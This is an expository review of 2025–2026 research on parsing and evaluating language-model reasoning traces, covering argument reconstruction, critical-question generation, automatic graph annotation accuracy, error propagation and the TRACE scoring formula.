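*TRACE*, the July 2026 paper on auditing AI agents, makes this a rule. If a formal test exists, such as a proof checker for a deductive claim, its result is final. The answers to critical questions are decisive only when no such test exists.

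Even a mathematical trace can contain a few steps that fit an argument scheme. "This resembles a problem with a known trick, so the trick should work here" is an argument from analogy. The analogy supports the choice of method, but the calculation that follows needs a separate check.

### Supplying the missing premise

The step about Pauling omits the premise that a prize-winning chemist is an expert on colds. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme. In the bridge example, the unstated premise was that a cracked bridge may be unsafe.

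In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) define argument reconstruction as extracting all the stated and unstated premises and arranging them so that the conclusion follows logically. When an argument is only meant to be plausible, they add a connecting premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." In the Pauling example, this premise might be "If an expert on colds says that vitamin C prevents them, then it does." Adding it makes the argument logically valid but no more convincing. The argument's weakness is now in the added premise, which a critic can read and reject.

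Their program, GAAR, works in a loop:

1. A language model looks for fallacies and writes a reconstruction.
2. The model translates it into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows.
3. The solver removes unused premises, and the model translates the rest back into English.
4. The model judges whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If not, the program tries again with this feedback.

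Ryu and colleagues ran the program with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, websites, a newspaper column and language models. The reconstructions had about eight premises each, and GPT-5.2 classified 41% of the premises as unstated.

On test arguments, all of the program's reconstructions were valid, compared with 59.2% when the same model wrote them from a single prompt. The program was hardly more faithful to the original arguments than the best prompted model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. A judge comparing the two preferred GPT-5.2's reconstructions in 48.8% of the cases that weren't ties.

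The reconstructions were useful as training data. Ryu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on them, and then on seven tasks such as judging argument quality and assessing legal reasoning. Both models did better on six of the seven tasks than versions with any other preparation. For the smaller model, the score on legal arguments rose from 47.2 without any preparation to 58.5, and accuracy at identifying an unstated warrant rose from 86.5% to 90.8%. Many of the other gains were only a point or two. The tasks all used arguments written for readers, so they didn't test whether such training improves a model's own traces or helps it analyse them.

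### Whose premise is it?

An argument can have more than one plausible missing premise. The step about Pauling could rest on "A prize-winning chemist is an expert on colds" or on "A famous scientist wouldn't say this without good evidence". Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that several reconstructions of an argument may be faithful, which makes training on only one questionable.

The model that wrote a trace may not have used either premise. It may have written the sentence because texts often mention Pauling and vitamin C together. A reconstructed premise is one the argument would need to work, so an error in it is not necessarily an error in the model's reasoning.

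*TRACE* deals with part of this problem by recording where each premise came from. It proposes that an AI agent should not store a memory or carry out a plan until a program has written a record of the claims behind it. The record divides a claim into Toulmin's parts, applies Walton's questions, and uses Dung's method to determine which objections stand. A part is "elicited" if the source supplied it when asked and "reconstructed" if the analyst supplied it. The record also includes the proportion of essential parts that the analyst had to reconstruct, with each part weighted by how much the argument depends on it.

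The distinction is useful, but a premise elicited from a model may not be one the model used. A model that agrees it was treating Pauling as an expert on colds may just be giving a plausible answer to the question.

The paper applies the method to the argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise mathematics scores, because students who take lessons score higher. The critical questions are whether family income could explain both the lessons and the scores, whether students who are good at mathematics are more likely to take up music, and whether tutoring would be cheaper. The argument addresses none of them. In the resulting record, the correlation is provisionally accepted if the data support it, judgment on the causal claim is deferred, and the recommendation is rejected as stated.

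This is an illustration rather than a test. A second example, about a flood rescue, uses invented numbers. The paper leaves experiments to future work but specifies some results that would count against the design. One would be that a model writing the whole record in a single pass does as well as the proposed eight-stage procedure, at a similar cost.

### Generating useful questions

A program that generates questions about a trace must also decide which ones are worth asking. *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this problem. Thirteen teams built systems that produced three questions about a contribution to a debate. A question was considered useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the text.

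The best system's questions were useful 67.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the better of two simple baselines. Some systems invented missing context, and some asked questions that supported the speaker's argument instead of challenging it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Usefulness is also somewhat subjective, and the annotators of Calvo Figueras and Agerri's dataset agreed on it with a kappa of only 0.54.

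*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with small models behind the winning system, in which mentioning schemes in the prompt didn't by itself produce more useful questions. By an automatic score, 57.7% of the selected questions were useful when the prompt didn't mention schemes and 56.5% when it did. Selecting from the combined output of both prompts raised this to 62.4%. Questions based on schemes tended to be repetitive, so the combination probably helped by adding variety.

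Choosing among the questions was a bigger problem than writing them. In another experiment by Favero and colleagues, a model picked three questions out of eight, and 59.3% of its choices were useful. Random choices would have given 55.9%, and perfect ones 93.5%. Choosing well would matter even more for a long trace, since 100 steps with six critical questions each would give a program 600 to choose from.

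### Questioning models about moral cases

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to the models themselves. Their protocol, published in September 2026, tests how well a model can defend its answer to a moral dilemma that has no agreed solution. They used 200 dilemmas and nine models, with four phases for each dilemma:

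1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning before the verdict from the justification that the user receives.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each of these texts, normally from a list of thirteen, and adapts its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score the answers, and the defence as a whole, using Trudy Govier's criteria. These are whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient reason for the conclusion.

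The most common scheme was value-based practical reasoning, which means recommending an action because it promotes a value. Suppose a model advises a student to report a friend for cheating because exams should be fair. The questions might be whether reporting the friend would make the exam fairer, whether another action would do so with less harm, and which other values reporting would undermine.

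The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A defence failed if it received the lowest mark on any criterion. The last column gives the share of dilemmas in which the reasoning and the justification used the same scheme.

| Model | Average score | Failed | Same scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | not available |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
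| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed, and people decided the remaining cases. But both judges were among the models tested. GPT-5.4's score covers only its justifications because its reasoning is encrypted. Llama's failure rate is partly an artefact, because the model often did not use the required answer format and the program then treated its whole response as reasoning.

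In most failures, the model gave insufficient reasons, and hedging seems to have been the main cause. Only 2.1% of the scores marked a model as having contradicted itself or abandoned its argument. More often, the model weakened its claim when questioned. Answers with low marks for sufficiency contained about 13 hedging words, such as "might" or "perhaps", per thousand words, compared with about 9 in the other answers.

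This makes the failure rates hard to interpret, because a model that concedes a good objection can lose marks for it. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. Claude's high failure rate may partly reflect a greater tendency to concede.

The models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, by 0.027 for the sufficiency of individual answers. However, they could read both texts when defending their reasoning, but only the justification when defending their justification. In addition, the "reasoning" for Claude and Gemini was a summary provided by the developer rather than the trace itself.

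The change of scheme between the reasoning and the justifications may be the most useful finding for studying traces. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning but 16% of the justifications, so a reader of only the justifications would overestimate how often the traces argued that way. Some of the changes may be classification errors, since only one model identified the schemes.

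A strong defence doesn't show how a model reached its verdict, because the model answers the questions afterwards and can give reasons that appear nowhere in the trace. Researchers could test how much this matters by asking a model to defend a trace from another model that reached the opposite verdict. If it defended that trace as well as its own, the score would mostly measure skill at defending a position.

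## How accurately programs can parse traces

Programs drew most of the graphs behind the findings on traces, so those findings can be no more reliable than the programs. Results on human text suggest that existing argument miners and discourse parsers trained on human text would work badly on traces, although reusing one would be the easiest approach.

### Reusing a parser trained on human text

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, tested how well argument miners perform on datasets they were not trained on. The task was simply to decide whether a sentence is an argument. They used 17 English datasets, ranging from medical abstracts to tweets, and trained four small language models on each: BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, which had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. They then tested every model on every dataset.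 Half the sentences were arguments, so guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best model's score averaged 0.79. When they came from different datasets, even the best of the four models scored below 0.79 in 97% of the tests, below 0.65 in 62%, and below 0.5 in 8%.

Part of the drop comes from differing definitions of an argument. Some datasets count any sentence containing a claim, while others require evidence or reasoning. A model can therefore apply the definition it learned correctly and still score lower on a dataset that uses a different one.

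The models also seem to have learned the wrong clues. Feger and colleagues removed connectives, other function words and punctuation, which turns "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" into "increase routes people transport easily". This cuts about half the words, including most of those that mark a sentence as an argument. Averaged over all pairs of datasets, BERT's score fell only from 0.58 to 0.56 and DistilBERT's from 0.56 to 0.55, while RoBERTa's stayed at 0.57. WRAP's fell more, from 0.61 to 0.56, so it had probably made some use of the missing words.

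Scores that close to guessing cannot fall much further, so the results within a single dataset are more informative. Without the function words, the best score fell from 0.89 to 0.87 on medical abstracts and from 0.78 to 0.73 on the student essays. The models could apparently recognise most arguments from their subject matter.

A trace about 17 × 24 shares no subject matter with essays on cloning or abstracts on glaucoma. It does share words like "so" and "because" with them, but most of these models hardly used such words. An argument miner of this kind would therefore have few useful cues in the trace, and it has no labels for plans or reflections. Larger models or models with more varied training might do better. When Feger and colleagues trained on 16 datasets and tested on the remaining one, the four models averaged between 0.63 and 0.66.

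Discourse parsers have a similar weakness. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (2023) reports that parsers trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles did much worse on GUM's mixed genres, while parsers trained on GUM lost only a little accuracy on the newspaper articles. The ability to divide text into units carried over about equally well in both directions.

No one seems to have published a test of an existing argument miner or discourse parser on reasoning traces. Lee and colleagues compare their scheme with schemes for human text but don't run an existing miner or parser. Kim and Yang trained the classifier in *TRACE* on traces, so it doesn't count as an existing argument miner.

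Lee and colleagues have released their 31 hand-annotated traces, so a direct test would take little work. Someone could run an essay parser on the traces, count both "infer" and "support" as support, and check whether the parser beats a rule that links every step to the one before it.

### Prompting a model to draw the graph

Lee and colleagues instead prompted general-purpose models with definitions and examples. The model labels all the steps of a trace at once, then makes a second pass to find the conclusions, because it sometimes failed to mark any in the first. To link the steps, it goes through them one at a time and lists the smallest set of earlier steps that each one needs, with a relation for each link.

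The prompt lists only the relations that a step with that label can have. A "negative" link, for example, can end only at a reflection. This prevents impossible combinations, but a wrong label can rule out the right relation. If the program labels "That can't be right" as reasoning, it cannot record a negative link to step 3 of the invented trace. It might choose "infer" instead, which would record the objection as a consequence.

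The table compares five models with the human annotation, using human-marked steps. (The Gemini version numbers come from the appendix to the paper, since those in the main text are inconsistent.)

| Annotator | Labels, F1 | Labels, alpha | Links, F1 | Links, alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.425 | 0.444 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.574 | 0.604 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.811 | 0.749 | 0.535 | 0.576 |
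| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.865 | 0.820 | 0.583 | 0.607 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.859 | 0.812 | 0.646 | 0.677 |
| Second human annotator | – | 0.885 | – | 0.919 |

The models differ much more on links than on labels. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an alpha of 0.67 for links, the level researchers often treat as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

An F1 of 0.646 is low for practical use. If precision and recall were equal, about a third of the program's links would have the wrong position or relation, and it would miss about a third of the links that human annotators marked. A trace of 455 steps has roughly 600 to 900 links, so the program would get 200 to 300 wrong and miss about as many.

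Gemini's most common labelling mistake was marking facts, reflections and conclusions as "reasoning". These mistakes also affected the links, particularly "negative" and "attack", the relations a reader most needs to find corrections.

Even these scores may be somewhat higher than the programs would get on the full collection. The 31 test traces include no debate questions and average about 70 steps, while the 1,260 traces that the programs annotated average nearly 200. The researchers also wrote the prompts using what they had learned from the annotators' disagreements on the test traces, then chose the best models by their scores on the same traces.

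### Why correcting a graph gives a higher score

Lee and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.869 for links and 0.909 for labels. They had one person review the program's annotation of 30 traces and change whatever seemed wrong, then scored the original annotation against the edited version.

Suppose a program and a person working independently each draw ten links, and seven of them match. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.7. Suppose the person instead edits the program's graph, and finds two of the other three links acceptable, even though they wouldn't have drawn them. For example, one might go to step 8 of the invented trace from step 7 instead of step 6, since both steps give 408. The person replaces only the third link, so F1 is 0.9 for the same program output.

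Missing links are even easier to overlook, because nothing on the page marks them. Someone building a graph from scratch has to ask what each step depends on, but someone editing a plausible graph can read through it without asking.

The figure of 0.869 therefore measures how much of the graph a reader would accept, and 0.646 measures how closely it matches what a person would draw independently. The lower figure is the better guide to accuracy. Two people rarely disagreed about links (their alpha was 0.919), so most of the model's mismatches are not matters of taste. Some are probably matters of convention, because the guidelines specify details such as which of several equivalent steps to link from, and a model could break such a rule without misunderstanding the trace. The two tests also used different traces, so not all of the difference comes from the method.

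### Links that nobody checks

Other checks of automatic graphs also test the links a program drew more than those it missed. Banfi and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to label each pair of steps with one of five relations or none. Two people and a Claude model then independently labelled 95 pairs from three traces. The small model agreed with the majority of these reviewers on 85.3% of the pairs (kappa 0.82).

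Most of the links the program drew were real; the reviewers saw no relation in only 4 of 76. But the researchers had selected pairs to cover each of the program's labels, so only 19 were unlinked. The reviewers saw a relation in three of those.

A trace of 60 steps has 1,770 pairs of steps. If the program left 1,500 of them unlinked and made this mistake at the same rate, it would miss more than 200 links. Three cases out of 19 are too few for a reliable estimate, but 85.3% agreement on the sample is compatible with many missing links.

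Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, found that most of the faulty inferences in a sample from their logic-puzzle graphs lacked a premise, while false links were less common. For these two programs, at least, the presence of a link in the graph is more reliable evidence than its absence.

### What changes with the annotator

If two programs annotate the same traces differently, a finding may depend on which program the researchers chose. Lee and colleagues tested this on DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME questions by replacing Gemini with GPT-5.1 as the annotator. They first looked at how often comments such as "That looks right" referred to correct steps.

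| Comment on the step | Correct steps, Gemini | Correct steps, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.4% | 78.6% |
| Uncertain | 59.6% | 73.5% |
| Negative | 49.1% | 63.2% |

With both annotators, steps with a positive comment were correct most often and steps with a negative one least often, but the difference was 29 percentage points with Gemini and 15 with GPT-5.1. The Gemini results suggest that when the model rejected a step outright, it was wrong about half the time, while the GPT-5.1 results suggest it was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

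The annotator affects these percentages by determining which steps have a negative comment and by influencing which steps are judged correct. A separate model judges each step using the question and the earlier steps within two links of that step. If the annotator misses a link, the judge's input can leave out a mistaken premise. This may be why 33.8% of the rejected steps counted as inheriting an earlier error with Gemini as the annotator, but only 16.3% with GPT-5.1.

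The share of errors that led to no answer was almost the same with Gemini (89.3%) and GPT-5.1 (89.7%). The share that led to a wrong answer was 7.0% with Gemini and 1.1% with GPT-5.1, while the share that led to a right answer was 3.7% with Gemini and 9.2% with GPT-5.1. With Gemini, these last two categories contained only 15 and 8 steps, so a few different links could reverse which was larger.

The two annotators could still both mistakenly judge that an error had no effect on later steps, because missing links make an error look more isolated than it is. Lee and colleagues therefore inspected 30 errors judged this way from several reasoning models. A missing link explained the judgment in only 10% of cases, so the main finding seems to hold.

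Berdoz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used six different models to extract claims from the same puzzle traces. With all six, DeepSeek's traces had the lowest average efficiency, a measure of how concentrated the reasoning is. But the average for Qwen3's traces ranged from 0.15 with GPT-5.2 to 0.29 with Qwen3 itself, and the six models disagreed on whether Qwen3's or Kimi's traces were the most efficient. Berdoz and colleagues conclude that no model systematically favoured traces from its own family, which may be true overall, but Qwen3's traces did get their highest average when Qwen3 extracted the claims.

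Even a single model can extract different claims from the same trace from one run to the next. When Berdoz and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 three times on the same traces, the sets of claims overlapped by 79% to 98% on average, depending on which model had written the trace.

### What it costs

Annotating the 1,260 traces cost Lee and colleagues about $2,600, or roughly $2 per trace and one cent per step. Labeling the links probably accounts for most of the cost, because each step needs a separate request and the program has to reread the earlier steps each time. Doubling the length of a trace would double the number of requests and make each one longer.

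The true cost may have been lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service repeatedly failed on 289 of the traces, so the researchers annotated those entirely with Gemini 3 Flash, which costs a quarter as much. Their figure of $1,572 for these traces matches Pro's price, but at the price they give for Flash, the cost would have been about $390.

The switch matters more for accuracy than for cost. Nearly a quarter of the traces have links from a model that scored 0.583 on the human-annotated set, while the model used for the rest scored 0.646. The traces given to the weaker model used about 2.6 million input tokens each, compared with less than half a million for the rest, so they were probably the longest. If so, the weaker model annotated the traces with the most links to find. Comparisons between long and short traces, or between models that write long and short ones, may partly reflect this difference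 in annotation accuracy.

Banfi and colleagues' method needs much less compute. Their small model ran on a consumer graphics card and took 2.28 minutes per trace, or about 21 hours for 545 traces averaging 62 steps.

### Which parts to rely on

Gemini 3 Flash labeled steps almost as consistently as humans, which makes the labels reliable enough for many purposes. Lee and colleagues point out that labels alone can separate reasoning from reflection, so a program that looks for errors could use them to skip steps that contain no reasoning. This would also save the work of finding the links.

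Links are accurate enough for comparing large groups of traces if the difference is big and a second annotator reproduces it. The exact percentages are unreliable, particularly for rare outcomes such as errors that lead to a wrong answer.

They are least reliable for explaining how a model reached one particular answer, because that can require a whole chain of links to be right. A program that finds each link with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others, would find all the links in a chain of five only 12% of the time. At 0.87, close to the score from the editing test, it would find them all about half the time. The chances improve if a trace offers more than one route to the answer. Even so, someone auditing a trace should not dismiss a step just because the graph shows no path from it to the answer.

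Training a parser on traces might improve the links. Lee and colleagues suggest training smaller models on their automatic annotation, which would reduce the cost, but those models would probably learn Gemini's mistakes too. Hand-annotated traces would be better, and results from human text suggest that it may not take very many to be useful. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, trained a discourse parser on only 40 Chinese documents that scored 0.318 for complete trees. The best model they prompted without training scored 0.194 on English texts with the same set of relations. This is only a rough comparison because the languages and models differ, but 40 documents is not many more than the 31 traces people have already annotated.

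## What the structure shows about errors and answer quality

To study how errors spread through a trace, researchers first have to decide which steps are wrong. Step 3 of the invented trace, "17 × 4 = 78", is plainly wrong, but step 4 is harder to classify because only its input is wrong. Mukherjee and colleagues would call step 3 a direct error, because everything it relies on is correct, and step 4 a propagated error, because it follows correctly from an earlier mistake.

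*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) avoids the problem by discarding every step after the first error. In one of its examples, a model wrongly drops the parentheses from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly. Discarding later steps gives clean data, but it would remove both the correction and the right answer from the invented trace. With links between steps, researchers can keep the later steps and separate new mistakes from inherited ones.

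Lee and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge each reasoning step, then checked 153 of the errors it flagged, from 50 traces. Of these, 94 were clear errors, 29 were partly errors and 30 were not errors. Precision is therefore 80.4% if partial errors count and 61.4% if they don't. The check covered only flagged steps, so it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

### Corrections along the way

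Reasoning models check their work throughout a trace. Lee and colleagues searched their graphs for local verification, in which a step in the middle of the reasoning confirms or contradicts an earlier one, or sets out a plan to check it. They found it 19.1 times per trace on average, compared with 6.1 times for rechecking a finished answer.

They then looked at explicit corrections, where a later step contradicts an earlier one, as step 5 contradicts step 3. The judge rated 64% of the original steps correct and 84% of their replacements. The replacements contributed to a correct final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

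Of the steps that models corrected, 64% were already correct. One likely reason is that the judge tests whether a step follows from the steps linked to it, and two contradictory steps can both pass this test if they start from different premises. Some of the links may also be wrong, since "attack" is one of the relations that the annotating model often missed. The improvement is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't mean that each correction fixed a real mistake.

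Rechecking a finished answer seems less productive. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which most such checks ended with the original answer, whether or not it was right. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reasoning lengthens responses to easy questions. On first-grade arithmetic problems, turning on reasoning raised a large Qwen model's accuracy from 97.4% to 100% but lengthened its average response from 47 words to 320. On GSM8K, a set of harder school problems, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5% and responses grew from 118 words to 1,022.

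To see where the extra words went, they divided traces into attempts at an answer and labelled each attempt's relation to an earlier one, for example as verification, correction or backtracking. In one common pattern, the model reached the right answer early and then continued to explore alternatives. They propose defining overthinking as continuing after the expected benefit of another attempt falls below a chosen threshold. (Their tool is also called TRACE, but it is unrelated to the score described below.)

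### Expressions of doubt

Comments such as "That looks right" and "I'm not sure about this" give some evidence of whether the steps they refer to are correct. On mathematics and science questions, Lee and colleagues found that 78.1% of steps with a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those with an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those with a negative one. A monitor that flagged every step with a negative comment as an error would therefore be right about 54% of the time.

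The pattern is clearer for direct errors. In DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME questions, 2.4% of the steps the model commented on positively were direct errors, compared with 17.1% of those it commented on negatively. When GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini drew the graphs, the figures were 3.6% and 22.4%. With either annotator, direct errors were at least six times as common among the steps with negative comments.

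Debate questions have no correct answers, so Lee and colleagues matched the steps to a collection of about 30,000 arguments that people had rated for quality. Steps with positive comments again tended to score higher than those with uncertain or negative ones. The ratings are noisy. Two nearly identical arguments against capital punishment, both saying that only God may decide who dies, had scores of 0.42 and 1.0. To reduce the noise, the researchers averaged the scores of all the arguments that matched a step.

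Doubt can also disappear as a trace continues. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan et al., 2026) describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace about a baseball player's statistics in the 1977 season. The model first gave the numbers with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them without the doubt, although the model had found no new evidence, and the final answer relied on them. Someone reading only the end of the trace would have no reason to doubt the numbers, but the links lead back to the uncertain step.

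### Steps that are wrong on purpose

A model sometimes writes a false statement to test it. For example, it might write in its trace, "Assume that 17 × 24 is 418. Then 418 must be divisible by 4, because 24 is. But it isn't." The assumption is false, and the model draws a false conclusion from it in the second sentence, but the reasoning is sound and rules out 418.

Lee and colleagues found 161 cases in which a later step refuted an assumption. In another 2,514 matches, one assumption led to another, as when a model considers an even number and then an odd one. Together these patterns covered 41.9% of the assumptions in their graphs. For such steps, a program that looks for errors should check whether the step follows from the assumption and whether the model has covered every case, instead of whether the step is true. Lee and colleagues suggest testing models on this kind of hypothetical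 reasoning, which researchers have rarely done.

### Where errors end up

Lee and colleagues used the links to sort the three reasoning models' errors by outcome, and report that 79.6% led to no answer, 6.0% to a right answer and 14.4% to a wrong one. These figures match a simple average over six combinations of model and question set, which gives the 61 errors in one combination as much weight as the 3,398 in another. Weighting every error equally gives a slightly lower share of errors that led to wrong answers.

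| Errors from | No answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, simple average | 79.6% | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| Reasoning models, all 8,134 errors | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, not a reasoning model | 38.2% | 20.2% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, not a reasoning model | 49.1% | 7.8% | 43.1% |

About 95% of the 8,134 errors come from science questions, but the result is almost the same for mathematics, where 82.5% of errors led to no answer. The two ordinary models are less consistent between the two subjects. For example, 90.0% of DeepSeek-V3's errors led to no answer in mathematics, compared with 28.9% in science.

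An error can lead to a right answer by luck, particularly on the science questions, which are multiple choice. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can write down a molecule incorrectly and still choose the right option. For Qwen2.5-32B, 23.3% of errors on the science questions led to a right answer, compared with 3.6% on mathematics.

The hand inspection of 30 unused errors shows why they had no effect. In 40% of the cases the model had switched to a different approach, and in 33% it had corrected the error directly. Another 10% belonged to an assumption that the model later rejected, and 7% were irrelevant facts. The rest were the missing links mentioned earlier.

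The reasoning models' science traces contained about 13 errors each, so even the 11.2% that led to a wrong answer amount to about 1.5 per trace. The error counts probably include only direct errors, since QwQ-32B's mathematics traces had 123 errors in roughly 13,700 steps, far fewer than one would expect if propagated errors counted too.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also tracked errors and found that a larger share propagated. Of the errors early in a trace, 33.5% propagated, 29.3% were followed by a correction, and the model bypassed the other 37.2%. Of the errors late in a trace, 22.5% propagated. Task difficulty mattered more than position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, 38.1% propagated on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but only 4.8% on GSM8K. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but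 in both, most errors had no lasting effect.

### Detecting errors with a graph

Many developers use step-scoring models, also known as process reward models, to find errors. These models score every step, including steps that make no claim, and they raise many false alarms on plans and reflections. Lee and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the leading models' lack of training on long reasoning traces. One of these models also reads at most 4,096 tokens, so it can't evaluate a late step in a long trace together with everything before it.

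Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that removes such steps first. A language model identifies the sentences that contain a checkable claim and the premises of each claim. The tool then checks facts by searching the web. To check an inference, it translates the premises and the conclusion into formal logic and uses a solver to test whether they fit together.

The test of ReasonDiag used 13 traces that people had annotated sentence by sentence. Of the 2,030 sentences, only 1,171 contained a checkable claim. ReasonDiag found 80.1% of the errors, while GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 65.8%. But ReasonDiag's precision was 0.306, compared with 0.432 for GPT-5, so about seven in ten of ReasonDiag's warnings were false.

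Part of the reason is that the solver reports an error whenever a premise is missing. It would reject the bridge argument because the text doesn't state that a cracked bridge may be unsafe. The tool also flags a factual claim if its web sources conflict or if it finds none. Chen and colleagues accepted more false alarms to miss fewer errors, since a person can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the evidence.

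Sixteen people tried the tool on two traces. Among them, a mathematics student started from a wrong answer and followed the links back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands without reducing the thousands digit. On average, the participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. All of them used it, so the study doesn't show how well they would have done with the plain text. Some found the display hard to read when many links crossed.

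Chen and colleagues' tool checks the content of each step. Banfi and colleagues tested the shape of the graph alone by training a neural network on the positions of the steps and the types of links between them, without the text. The network identified 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of the hallucinated ones, meaning steps that GPT-5 Mini had classified as invalid when read in isolation. This makes sense, because the incorrect step "17 × 4 = 78" could have the same links as the correct step "17 × 4 = 68".

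The shape was more useful for predicting whether the final answer was right. On science questions, the network was correct 64.8% to 70.5% of the time for three models, about two percentage points better than Jiang and colleagues' trees. When it correctly predicted a right answer, it relied mostly on the first quarter of the trace, where the model tended to plan and divide up the problem. When it predicted a wrong answer, it relied more on steps that combined many lines of reasoning. Berdoz and colleagues found a related pattern in their logic puzzles, where the first false claim tended to appear after a longer chain of inferences in traces with more concentrated reasoning.

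### Scoring a trace by its labels

Kim and Yang's *TRACE* score uses no links at all. It takes the labels from their classifier and measures two things: whether each sentence has an acceptable combination of labels, and whether each sentence follows suitably from the one before. The total is

$$\text{TRACE} = 0.7\,V + 0.3\,C.$$

The first part, state validity, is

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{s \in S} J(l_i, s), \qquad J(l, s) = \frac{|l \cap s|}{|l \cup s|},$$

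where $N$ is the number of sentences, $l_i$ is the set of labels on sentence $i$, and $S$ is a list of acceptable sets. $J$ is the number of labels that two sets share, divided by the number of different labels in both. The acceptable sets are claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation on their own, plus five pairs such as claim with data. None of them includes monitoring, a qualifier or a rebuttal, so a sentence with only those labels scores 0.

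The second part, transition coherence, is

$$C = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good} - \text{bad}}{\text{total}} + 1\right),$$

which counts transitions from each label on one sentence to each label on the next. Going from data to a claim is good, as is going from monitoring to a claim. Going from monitoring to a qualifier is bad, because Kim and Yang regard it as hesitation without progress. Transitions on neither list are neutral.

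For steps 2 to 6 of the invented trace, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Labels | Validity | Transitions from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. 17 × 20 = 340. | Data | 1 | – |
| 3. 17 × 4 = 78. | Data | 1 | 1 neutral |
| 4. So the total is 418. | Claim | 1 | 1 good |
| 5. Wait, 17 × 4 is 68. | Monitoring, data | 0.5 | 2 neutral |
| 6. So the total is 408. | Claim | 1 | 2 good |

The average validity is 0.9. Three of the six transitions are good and none is bad, so coherence is 0.75. The score is therefore 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.855.

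If the model had stopped at step 4 with the wrong total, validity would be 1 and coherence would still be 0.75, for a score of 0.925. A trace that got 17 × 4 right the first time would also score 0.925. The formula therefore gives the trace with an uncorrected error the same score as the correct one, and a higher score than the trace that finds and fixes the error.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that the score measures how an argument is organised, not whether it is correct. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a chemistry question wrongly, but its trace scored 0.86. In another, a small OpenAI model diagnosed a patient correctly, but its trace scored 0.42. They describe the second trace as hesitant and brittle. However, in one of the sentences that scored 0, the model rules out schizophrenia because the symptoms had lasted only six weeks, which is a sound and ordinary way to reach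 a diagnosis.

### Does the score predict right answers?

Kim and Yang calculated average scores for seven models on 39 benchmarks, using 26,320 traces. Across the 273 model-benchmark pairs, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.74, while trace length's was only −0.15. Within each model, the score's correlation with accuracy was between 0.78 and 0.91.

These correlations probably make the score look more useful than it is. Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the ones that gave the highest correlation with benchmark accuracy, so the result may be weaker on new benchmarks. More seriously, question difficulty could explain the correlation, as with "wait".

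Comparing models on the same questions removes much of that effect. On the AIME, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32%, but their average scores were almost identical, at 0.581 and 0.582. Across all seven models, the published AIME figures give a correlation of about 0.32 between accuracy and average score, but seven models are too few to conclude much from this. Right answers scored higher than wrong ones in every subject, but the average difference was only 0.04 to 0.07.

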